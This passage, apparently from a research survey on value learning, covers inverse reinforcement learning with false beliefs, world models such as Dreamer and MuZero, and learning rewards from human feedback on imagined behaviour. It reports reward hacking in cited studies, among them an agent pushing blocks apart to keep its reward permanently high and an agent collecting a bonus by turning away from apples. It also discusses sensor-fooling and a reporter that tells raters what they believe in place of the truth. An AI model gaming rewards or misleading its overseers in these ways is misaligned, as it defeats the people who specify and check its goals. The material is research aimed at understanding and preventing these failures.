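over the recorded steps. The second term comes from a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded outcomes were likely. Its strength, λ, represents how accurate the learner expects the demonstrator's beliefs to be. In the traveller example, the estimated belief is 30% when λ is close to 0, 51% when λ is 1 and 76% when λ is 10.

Wei and colleagues say SERD resembles their own method with a very small λ. This is true of SERD's general form, where nothing ties the believed dynamics to the recorded outcomes, but not of the satellite experiment, which fitted the shared transition model to choices and outcomes with equal weight. That amounts to a λ of 1.

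When λ is small, the method tends to infer dynamics that make the demonstrator's actions look better than they are. An action looks like a good choice if it earns a high reward or leads to valuable states. Each update therefore raises both the reward for the demonstrator's actions and the believed chance that they lead to valuable states, and lowers both for the actions the learner would have taken instead. Only the second term of the objective limits how optimistic the believed dynamics can become.

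Wei and colleagues showed this in a five-by-five grid, with an expert travelling from the lower left corner to the upper right. Each learner received 100 trajectories of 50 steps and expressed its reward as a probability distribution over target squares. The true distribution had all its probability on the upper right corner. The learner with a λ of 0.001 put 21% there, the two-stage learner 36%, and the learners with a λ of 0.5 and 10 put 43% and 41% there. The learners with a λ of 0.5 and 10 put most of the rest on the squares next to the goal, while the other two also gave high rewards to squares much further away.

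The researchers then simulated each learner's policy in its own transition model. The two-stage learner made many impossible diagonal moves in random directions. With a λ of 0.001, the impossible moves mostly pointed toward the goal, as if the expert had believed that the dynamics would move it closer. Larger values of λ produced fewer impossible moves. Since all four learners had the same data, the comparison suggests that using the expert's choices can improve a two-stage estimate if the recorded outcomes have enough influence.

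### Why accurate beliefs lead to cautious plans

A large λ also makes the learner plan as though any action outside the data might have its worst possible outcome. Wei and colleagues show this by splitting the discounted log likelihood of the expert's choices into three parts:

(the expert's total reward in the real environment) − E[V(s₀)] + (an error term)

Here V(s₀) is the value of the best soft policy from the starting state under the believed dynamics. The error term measures how far the next state's value, as predicted by the believed dynamics, is from its actual value along the expert's path. A large λ forces the model to predict the recorded transitions accurately, so the error term is close to zero and only the first two parts matter.

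The expert's real reward does not depend on the believed dynamics, so to increase the likelihood, the learner must change the dynamics to lower V(s₀), making the best available plan look worse. It can do this only where it has no data, because λ keeps the model close to the recorded outcomes. The resulting model is accurate on the recorded transitions and pessimistic about the rest.

If an expert knows the world well and never takes a certain route, that route probably has something wrong with it. Unlike the methods in the previous section, BM-IRL needs no separate penalty for uncertainty, because its caution follows from the assumption that the expert is well informed.

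The same idea appears in offline reinforcement learning with known rewards. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) credits Uehara and Sun (2021) with treating the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the worst dynamics still plausible given the data. Wei and colleagues adapted RAMBO, a practical algorithm for this game, to IRL.

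Like the uncertainty penalty of Zeng and colleagues, this caution can hide a preference. If the expert avoids a reliable route because they dislike where it leads, the learner can explain the avoidance by assuming that the route fails. If the learner later gets accurate information about the route, it might take the expert to the place they were avoiding.

### The performance bound

Wei and colleagues also limit how far the learner's total reward in the real environment can differ from the expert's. The difference is at most

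ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2ε_P) / (1 − γ)².

The policy error ε_π is the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's actions, where π is the learned policy. The model error ε_P measures how much the learned transition probabilities differ from the real ones, using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between them along the expert's path. C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the learner visits a pair to how often the expert does. R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

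Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the policy term by 10 and the model term by about 110. Wei and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect simultaneous estimation to perform well in general unless it explicitly encourages accurate dynamics.

The bound gives a weak numerical guarantee. Suppose there are four actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, C is 2 and ε_P is 0.0002, which corresponds to misplacing about one percentage point of probability. With a discount of 0.9, the model term alone is about 12.9, although total rewards can only range from −10 to 10. The policy term also stays above zero when the learner perfectly copies an expert who acts randomly. If the expert chooses evenly between two actions in every state, ε_π is at least 0.69. C is infinite if the learner goes anywhere the expert never goes. Worst-case dynamics may help with this by discouraging the learner from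 leaving familiar states.

### Results on simulated robots

For continuous tasks, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with samples. BM-IRL starts from recorded states and simulates two futures in the learned model, one beginning with the expert's action and one with the learner's. It adjusts the reward and the dynamics to favour the first future, while also fitting the dynamics to the recorded transitions. Robust model-based IRL (RM-IRL), a simpler version for large λ, updates the reward by comparing the expert's recorded trajectories with simulated ones. It updates the dynamics only to lower the value of the learner's simulated futures and to fit the recorded transitions.

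The researchers tested both on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They gave each learner ten expert trajectories and one of three transition datasets of differing quality. They compared the results with published scores for CLARE, two imitation methods and the two-stage method of Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on BM-IRL.

The two new algorithms outperformed the others in six of the nine combinations and came very close to the best in two more. In the remaining one, the half-cheetah with transitions recorded during a medium policy's training, the two-stage method did significantly better. Wei and colleagues think this dataset contained too little expert behaviour, so that worst-case dynamics made the learner too cautious. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine combinations, but its training was less stable, and its performance sometimes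 alternated between near-expert and mediocre.

In both algorithms, fitting the transitions had 100 times the weight of the adversarial changes to the dynamics, but when the researchers made the adversarial weight very small, the policies severely exploited errors in the model.

These scores show that joint estimation can produce strong policies from little expert data. They are weaker evidence that the inferred rewards and beliefs are accurate. The experts had trained in the same simulator used for evaluation, so a prior favoring accurate beliefs suited them well. Wei and colleagues did not test experts with false beliefs on these robots, and they leave choosing a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

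### Can rewards and dynamics absorb each other's errors?

The main objection to joint estimation is that a mistake in the reward can compensate for a mistake in the dynamics. Wei and colleagues give the exact exchange rate. If the learner changes the believed transition probabilities by ΔP and the reward by

ΔR = −γ ΔP V,

every Q-value stays the same, and so does the behaviour. For instance, if a next state has a value of 10 and the alternative has a value of 0, the learner can raise the believed chance of reaching the better state by ten percentage points and lower the reward for the action by 0.9. This is the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues' result implies when beliefs are unknown.

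Restricting the reward removes only some of these exchanges. Herman found this with a version of SERD for demonstrators who compute values as though all their later choices will be optimal. Without a prior, this version predicted behaviour on the original satellite map better than the other methods, but its transition model was less accurate and it did poorly on the new map. It had distorted the rarely visited forest transitions to fit the choices more closely, and this error could not be detected from its good predictions on the original map.

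The simulated user with confused buttons is a harder test because that user's beliefs were false. Reddy and colleagues found that a variant of SERD did better than chance on it, but much worse than learning the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. The comparison is not quite even, since known rewards are extra information, but it suggests that the ambiguity causes trouble in practice as well as in proofs.

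One way to reduce overfitting is to add priors. When Herman added a prior that favoured spread-out transition probabilities, along with mild restrictions on the reward and choice parameters, the version of SERD that had overfitted also did best on the new map. Herman also considers other priors, such as one that keeps the transition model close to a reference model. Any of these priors can mislead if it doesn't suit the environment. For example, a preference for spread-out probabilities would be unhelpful in a world where moves never fail.

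The accuracy prior has a more specific weakness, which appears in the traveller example if the learner no longer knows what the goal is worth. Any λ above 0 then sets the success rate to the observed 80%, and the learner undervalues the goal exactly as a two-stage learner would. The learner cannot discover the traveller's error because the prior removes the ambiguity by assuming that the traveller is right.

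Another solution is to collect more transitions, including ones from people or policies that behave differently from the expert. These leave the learner less freedom to distort its model of the real dynamics. In the robot tests, they came from a separate dataset. But they provide no information about a demonstrator's false beliefs. Once the data cover every relevant state and action, the expert's choices also add little information about the real dynamics, so joint estimation loses its main advantage over two-stage estimation.

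Partial knowledge of the reward helps more, because the learner can compare people's choices against it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several studies that use such knowledge. In one of them, Milliken and Hollinger (2017) used the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate people's expertise in a driving task. A learner can conclude that a driver who keeps hitting obstacles is making mistakes without knowing everything the driver wants.

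### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*General agents contain world models* (2025) examines what an agent's behaviour reveals about the dynamics when its goals are known. It finds that one goal is not enough to determine the transition function fully. The learner must know the best policy for several goals, just as IRL needs several environments to determine a reward. The result concerns the real dynamics, which a sufficiently capable agent must have learned, and not the agent's subjective model. Recovering the subjective model would require further assumptions about the agent's consistency.

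*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a related theorem for an agent with a known utility function. A tester changes variables in the environment or hides some of the agent's observations, tells the agent about each change, and records its policy. If the agent always does nearly as well as possible, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The error shrinks to zero as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. In a simple case, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. If the agent is known to want only to cure the patient, its choice shows which treatment it considers more likely to work, but the choice shows much less if the agent might also care about the cost.

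Other researchers have extended worst-case planning, again with known or recorded rewards. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces ROMBRL, which trains a policy and a world model together. The policy moves first to maximise reward, and the world model then minimises it within limits set by the data. ROMBRL outperformed several other offline methods on 12 noisy robot tasks and three simulated tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

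*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) learns the reward and the dynamics together. It splits the error in a policy's estimated value into one part due to the reward and another due to the dynamics. An adversarial policy then looks for states and actions where the sum of the two errors is largest, which shows where the learner should collect more data. In practice, a critic network learns to distinguish real combinations of state, action, reward and next state from simulated ones. This avoids the exchange between rewards and dynamics because the data include the real rewards. Value learning lacks that check because a demonstrator's choices don't record how much the demonstrator valued each result.

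In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe combining model-free IRL with economists' two-step estimators as a promising direction. Such methods could handle much larger problems than SERD, but a model-free learner does not represent the demonstrator's beliefs separately.

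## Rewards defined on a learned state

In a grid world, the goal is a particular set of squares, and a reward function can list them. A robot with a camera has to construct its own states, usually as several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from recent images. A reward for reaching the goal must then be computed from those numbers, even though they have no labels to show what each one represents.

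A reward function defined on a learned state can be wrong even if the transition probabilities are right. Suppose a learned model predicts every future image perfectly, and its state z is a list of 512 numbers. If we swap the seventh and eighth numbers and change the transition model and image decoder to match, every prediction stays the same. But a reward of 1 whenever the seventh number exceeds 0.5 now depends on what used to be the eighth number. Any reversible re-encoding of z can likewise leave the predictions unchanged, so even perfect predictions do not show which function of z means "goal reached". Two training runs on the same data can easily produce different encodings.

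In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the learned state as z = φ(h), where h is the history of observations and actions and φ is the encoder. Zhu takes the reward function as given and notes in a footnote that designing one is an important engineering problem in itself.

### Learning from a reward signal

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents avoid most of this difficulty because the environment sends them a reward. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. The agent fits a transition model to the next states and a reward predictor to the rewards, for example by minimising the average of [R(z,a) − r]², where R(z,a) is the predicted reward and r is the reward received. If the environment sends 1 whenever the robot docks at its charger, the predictor learns whatever pattern in z accompanies docking. If another training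 run encodes docking differently, the predictor learns that encoding instead.

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, works this way. In the first three versions, an encoder combines each new image with a summary of the past to produce the latent state, the agent's compressed description of its situation. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A second reconstructs the image from the latent state, which forces the state to retain what the image shows. A third, the reward head, predicts the reward. The agent then practises "in imagination". Starting from a recorded situation, its policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state, the reward head predicts the reward, and the process repeats for several steps. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the last step. *Mastering diverse control tasks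 through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third version outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

The fourth version learns from recordings alone. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave Dreamer 4 a dataset of 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions, and did not let it play the game during training. It learns in three phases:

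1. A network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The researchers add a policy, which imitates the players, and a reward head. They define 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and use the game events logged in the dataset to mark when a player completed one.
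3. The policy practises in imagined games to increase the predicted reward, while the dynamics model stays fixed.

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real 60-minute games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average to get a diamond, or roughly 24,000 actions. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, to imitate the players, and the resulting policy made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4's advantage over imitation was greatest on the hardest items. It was the first agent to learn to get diamonds from recordings alone.

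Two design choices keep the reward from distorting the learned transitions. The dynamics model is not given the current task, so the agent's goal can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. The researchers drew half of the training sequences from successful play and sampled the other half without regard to success. They trained the dynamics only on the second half, because otherwise the model would have predicted success too often.

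The reward head depends on what the state contains, so it can reward having a diamond correctly only if the state keeps representing the diamond. Hafner and colleagues report on the project's website that the reward head identifies success accurately even in imagined scenes. But the model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes become unclear or change.

Predicting a given reward signal is different from inferring what people want. Dreamer 4's reward head learns which scenes accompany certain entries in a game log. Researchers chose those entries, and neither they nor the agent inferred the players' goals from the recordings. If a player spent an hour building a pretty house, the reward for finding a diamond would be zero throughout. Value learning has to begin without the rewards that these agents receive.

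### MuZero and value equivalence

Reconstructing images takes capacity, and much of an image may not matter. The Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announces Dreamer-CDP, a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, points out that reconstruction can draw an agent's attention to visually rich but irrelevant detail. A model trained to reconstruct images can also neglect small things that matter. A vase that covers nine pixels makes up about 0.2% of a 64-by-64-pixel image, so blurring it adds little to the reconstruction error.

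MuZero goes further and trains its state only on quantities it needs for planning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and produces a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value. During training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence, applies the actions one after another for five steps, and adjusts all three functions to reduce

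Σ [reward error + value error + policy error], with the sum over the steps,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The reward targets are the rewards actually received. The policy targets come from searching ahead with the model, and the value targets come from later rewards and the search. No term compares the hidden state with an image or with the real state of the game.

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules that AlphaZero's search relied on, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect model, even when the searches were about 100 times as long as those in training.

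Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains why such a model can be sufficient. Take a policy π and any function v of the state. The Bellman update of v is

r(s,a) + γE[v(s')], averaged over the actions a that π takes in s.

Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes it as an advantage that such models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that a small class of models can be sufficient for a restricted set of policies and functions even if it could not reproduce the environment. Enlarging either set can only rule out more models.

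In practice the equivalence is approximate and depends on which policies generated the model's training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies. MuZero still works because its search favours actions to which its policy network gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

### The vase

A robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel across a room. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes three, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per move they are worth 8.1 and 7.29. The direct route passes a table, where the robot knocks over a vase on 40% of trips. Breaking the vase does not slow the robot down or change its reward.

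For this reward, a model whose state records only the robot's position predicts every reward and the value of every route exactly, and it is value equivalent to the real room for all functions of position. The network can therefore minimize its training loss on reward, value and policy without representing the vase.

Later the owner explains that a delivery is worth 5 less if the vase is broken at the end. The direct route is now worth 0.81 × (10 − 0.4 × 5) = 6.48, so the robot should go round. But "delivered, vase intact" and "delivered, vase broken" are the same state in its model, so any reward defined on that state gives both the same score. If the owner rates only deliveries by the direct route, the average rating is 8. Using that score for every delivery, the robot correctly values the direct route at 6.48 but undervalues the way round at 0.729 × 8 = 5.83, so it keeps taking the direct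 route. Further ratings do not help, because the direct route has the higher value for any positive score.

The owner could instead attach a penalty to the direct move itself. That would work on the first trip, but once the vase had broken, the robot would keep avoiding a route that could do no more harm. A lasting fix requires adding the vase to the state, and the robot must then also learn which actions break it. It can learn this from its old images if it has kept them, but not if it has kept only hidden states, which don't contain the information.

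A value learner is especially prone to this problem because it usually has to build its model before it has learned the reward, so it cannot determine which variables are safe to drop. To work for every reward the learner has not ruled out, the state must keep every variable that any of those rewards depends on, which brings back much of the irrelevant detail that value equivalence was meant to remove.

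### Objective mismatch

Keeping everything in the learned state also has a drawback. Most world models are trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, while the policy is trained to maximise reward. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this difference objective mismatch, after finding that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the reward a policy earns by using it. A driving model that predicts the movement of leaves very well and braking distances slightly badly can have a lower total error than a model with the opposite strengths, but it is worse for driving.

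*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that try to solve the problem and sorts their methods into four groups. Methods in the first group correct for differences between the training data and the situations the policy meets. Those in the second treat model learning and planning as a single problem of probabilistic inference. Those in the third look for value-equivalent models, and those in the fourth train the model through the planning procedure.

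The survey assumes that the reward function is known, and the remedies depend on it, directly or through values, to determine which errors matter. In value learning, the reward is unknown. A learner could alternate between using its current guess at the reward to improve the model and using the model to improve the guess. But if the first guess leaves out the vase, the learner may drop the vase from the model, and then no later guess can include it.

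### Utility functions on a learned model

Theorists discussed the same difficulty for idealised agents before most of these systems existed. Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), starts from the difference between a signal and a want. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, and it serves people's goals only while that is the best way to get reward. Dewey proposes "value learners", which are uncertain about the right utility function (a scoring of outcomes) and learn about it from experience. A value learner chooses the action with the highest

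Σ P(h|a) Σ P(U|h) U(h),

where the first sum is over possible complete histories h of actions and observations and the second is over candidate utility functions U. If a history makes the learner 70% confident in a function that scores it 10 and 30% confident in one that scores it 5, the history counts for 8.5.

The designer has to supply P(U|h), which determines what counts as evidence about the utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann's later argument shows that this is a demanding requirement, because the designer must build normative assumptions into P(U|h). The candidate functions also score histories of observations, so a function that values an intact vase must identify, from camera images and motor commands, the histories in which the vase survives.

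Scoring observations carelessly can also reward an agent for fooling its own sensors. If utility depends on the camera showing a vase, the agent can hang a photograph of one in front of the lens. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its history, then calculate utility from the state of that model. If the model represents the vase and the camera separately, covering the lens doesn't affect the vase and leaves the agent less well informed, so the agent has no reason to do it. The paper gives two worked examples.

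Hibbard also acknowledges that this method cannot work in every possible environment. The designer cannot name a variable in a model the agent has yet to learn, so the utility function must begin as a specification that the agent matches to some structure in the model, such as "the object on the table that shatters when it falls". Such a specification makes assumptions about the environment, and these will not hold everywhere. Hibbard thinks the method should work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. That is plausible for vases, but it is harder to write a matching specification for a person's health or dignity, and a poor one may still match the photograph.

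### When the model changes

A reward function that fits the agent's learned states may stop fitting if those states change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of states or things it uses to describe the world. A utility function defined on the old states may be undefined on the new ones, in which case the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal.

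De Blanc studies this for models with finitely many states. He looks for a probabilistic mapping between the old and new states under which the two models behave as similarly as possible, then gives each new state the average utility of the old states that correspond to it. Suppose an agent's old model has a lamp that is either on (worth 1) or off (worth 0), and its new model adds a dim state. If the dim lamp behaves half like a lit one and half like an unlit one, the dim state is worth 0.5.

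The calculation is clear, but whether a dim lamp is half as good as a bright one depends on why anyone wanted the lamp. It may be useless for reading but just as good for finding the door, and the agent cannot learn which purpose matters from the lamp's behaviour. Symmetry causes a sharper failure. If two rooms look alike and respond identically to every action, but the agent values only one of them, then a mapping that swaps the rooms fits as well as the correct one. This is the re-encoding problem again, and more accurate transitions do not solve it. De Blanc's paper argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such changes and offers his method as one possible approach.

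### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces the difficulty to the person's model of the world. Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in that model, meaning things they infer but do not observe directly. For example, a mother wants her son abroad to be happy, and his happiness is a variable in her model that she estimates from his letters. A machine that forged cheerful letters would raise her estimate without making him any happier. But the machine cannot maximise the son's happiness itself unless something in its own model corresponds to the variable in hers.

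In Wentworth's problem, the person's model and an accurate model of the world may contain different variables. For example, someone who wants to appease the spirit of a river has a preference over a variable that no accurate model of the river contains. Translating it into a preference for clean water is an interpretation that the person might reject. The methods in earlier sections for inferring false beliefs do not cover this case, because they describe the person's model and the real world with the same states.

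In a reply, Abram Demski (2021) distinguished Wentworth's question from several related problems, including mismatched ontologies, the failure of behaviour to identify values, and the manipulation of people. The distinction is useful because solving one problem need not solve the others. For example, a machine that never manipulates people might still have no variable for happiness.

The most hopeful answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth himself has developed. Under this hypothesis, very different learners studying the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise what matters for predicting distant things. Trees and vases are likely examples of such concepts. If the hypothesis is true, the machine's model probably contains most of the variables people care about, and the remaining task is to find them.

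Finding these concepts can still go wrong, because the hypothesis concerns models that learn to predict the world, while a reward predictor learns to predict a signal. Suppose people rate a machine's answers and mark down those they recognise as false. A predictor that uses the concept "true" from the machine's model will do well. One that uses "what the rater believes" will do at least as well, since it also predicts the raters' mistakes. Both concepts may be natural and easy to find. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, centres on the same difficulty. It considers training a network to answer questions about another network's predictions. The trained network can learn to translate those predictions honestly or to say what a human observer would conclude, and the two methods give the same answers wherever the humans who check them are right. Better-informed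 raters make fewer mistakes, and long training on varied judgements provides far more information than a single score, but the problem remains for facts that no rater can check.

### Language models as simulators

If the state is text, a reward can at least refer to things by name. A language model that has read about online shopping can recognize "order placed" without anyone having to find the numbers that represent it. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to simulate both the next observation and the reward for training other agents. The system in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses one prompt to generate the environment's responses, including a human user's next message, and another to grade the agent. In *From Word to World* (2025), researchers collected successful practice runs inside a simulated environment, using the simulator's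 own predictions to determine which runs had succeeded.

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DreamGym around a simulator trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model. At each step, the simulator receives the task, the history so far, the agent's latest action and similar recorded steps. It writes out its reasoning, then the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 at the final step if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. DreamGym also creates new tasks by varying those the agent completes about half the time.

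The researchers trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in the real environments. WebShop is a shopping site, ALFWorld sets household tasks, and WebArena uses realistic websites. The table gives success rates in per cent for an agent based on the same Llama model and trained with GRPO, one of the two algorithms.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
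|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Training in the simulator nearly matched training in the real environment on two benchmarks and beat it on the third, although success on WebArena stayed low. The count of zero real steps leaves out the recorded steps used to train the simulator. Removing the simulator's written reasoning lowered success on WebShop from 63.9% to 55.8%.

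The final agents were graded in the real environments, so the results show that the simulated rewards were close enough to the benchmarks' own success criteria to be useful, but not that the simulator can identify what a shopper wants. Unlike Dreamer 4's dynamics model, this simulator is given the task when it predicts the next state. If it predicts that the purchase will succeed, it may generate a false confirmation page and then reward the agent for reaching it.

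The simulator also shortens each web page to a list of its elements, leaving out what Chen and colleagues consider irrelevant, such as headers and tags. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it can lead to the same mistake as in the vase example. If the shortened page omits a ticked box that starts a monthly subscription, the agent can buy the right shoes and earn a reward of 1 while also signing the customer up for the subscription.

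In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a language model simulates only the observations, and a separate checklist for each task describes the final conditions that earn a reward. Training an agent in 4,000 simulated environments raised its scores on two benchmarks of everyday computer tasks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. The team calls the state the bottleneck because the gains shrink when the simulator starts from too little detail about the environment. In a test with software tools, practice in a plain simulation lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. Giving the simulator detailed instructions on how to respond at each turn, including the final state that counts as success, raised the rate to 36.1%.

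Another safeguard is to check some of the predicted rewards. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that write and run machine learning experiments. Running every experiment is slow, so a language model reads the agent's code and predicts its score. The predicted score is the true score plus a systematic bias and random noise. A constant bias would do no harm, because training compares several solutions to the same task, but if the bias favoured certain kinds of solution, the agent would learn to produce them. So the researchers actually run about 10% of the groups of solutions. They use the results to correct the predictions, and give the real scores more weight when the predictions are poor. Training was three to four times as fast as with real runs alone, and the agents performed better.

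This correction works because running the code reveals the true score. No program can determine whether a customer wanted the subscription, so a similar check on a learned reward would have to come from the customer.

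## Human feedback on imagined behaviour

If a world model can predict what an action would lead to, a person can judge the action before anyone takes it. The learner uses the model to generate imagined behaviour, shows it to a person and fits a reward function to their answers. It can ask about a car leaving the road, which recordings of competent drivers rarely show, without driving a real car off the road. But the person is judging the model's prediction, so a wrong prediction can make their feedback misleading.

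### ReQueST

In Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, three of the researchers behind the Lunar Lander study and two from DeepMind describe ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The learner starts without knowing the dynamics, the reward or which states are unsafe. It works as follows:

1. The learner trains a generative model on transitions from random exploration. The model gives each trajectory τ a probability p(τ), based on its starting state and its transitions.
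2. The learner searches for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J scores how informative the user's answer is likely to be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be.
3. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The learner retrains an ensemble of four neural networks to predict the labels, then returns to step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. An agent plans in the real environment with the learned dynamics and the learned reward.

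Each label has a fixed reward, and the learned reward for a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probability of each label. In one task, good steps earn 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good, a 10% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe gets a learned reward of −0.2.

In each round the learner produces one trajectory for each of four versions of J:

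- The first favours trajectories on which the networks disagree most.
- The second favours high predicted reward. If the user labels such a trajectory neutral or unsafe, the learner has found a case of reward hacking before any agent could act on it.
- The third favours low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states.
- The fourth favours trajectories unlike those already labelled. This helps most at the start, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide to what they don't know.

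Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks with simulated users, who labelled each step according to the true reward. The first task was to recognise handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the test environment. The second was to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. The agent started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. The third was Car Racing, a video game in which the learner's only input is images. In two baselines, the users labelled only real trajectories from the training environment, generated either by the best policy for the current reward or by random actions.

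ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines. On the map, its reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The baselines' reward models detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The map also produced a case of reward hacking. The first demonstrations ran up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher rewards past the goal in that direction. The high-reward queries clustered there, and the error disappeared after the user labelled them neutral.

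These tests suited the method. ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, when the researchers evaluated the digit and map rewards in the training environment instead. For the map they also wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to 0, so a query could jump from the starting point to anywhere. The map result therefore shows the value of asking about places the agent has not been, but it does not test a learned world model. In Car Racing, which does test one, the best queries followed the learned dynamics strictly, and leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data.

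### Real people in a 3D world

Random exploration can itself be dangerous, and simulated users never get tired or confused. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

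Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and try everything without falling. Their 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames, were used to train the dynamics model. A contractor then watched short imagined clips and drew a "reward sketch" for each, a curve that rises as the agent nears an apple and drops to the minimum near the edge. The contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random actions, then two hours sketching 200 clips of the behaviour that the reward model scored highest or lowest.

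Exploration took 160 hours of human work and feedback took 10. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, but the dynamics model kept improving with more data.

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST's agent with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true rewards. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but it first fell more than 900 times even in the best case. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidents by contractors during exploration. The researchers then removed every trajectory that contained a fall, collected new sketches and trained again. The new agent was about as safe, so the dynamics model did not need examples of falls. Contractors had marked the area near the edge as bad, which was enough to keep the agent away.

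A second version of the arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the reward that a standard agent receives. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high, and hardly did the task. ReQueST's agent learned from sketches in which people marked touching a block as bad, and was the only agent that could do the task.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to real applications. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating one. The program detected eating as a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop, so the agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the agent did in the actual arena, which would be unsafe on a busy road. The approach also works best when danger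 increases gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no nearly unsafe states for people to record. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups in the hope that the model generalises.

### Choosing what to show

ReQueST's search for informative trajectories is slow. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) measured more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step Car Racing clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips behind the safest ReQueST model. The paper's own method, DROPJ, instead lets a person play the game inside the learned simulator, occasionally crashing on purpose. Five minutes of play supplied all the clips. Rewards learned from them led to higher scores than ReQueST's, though the difference fell just short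 of statistical significance.

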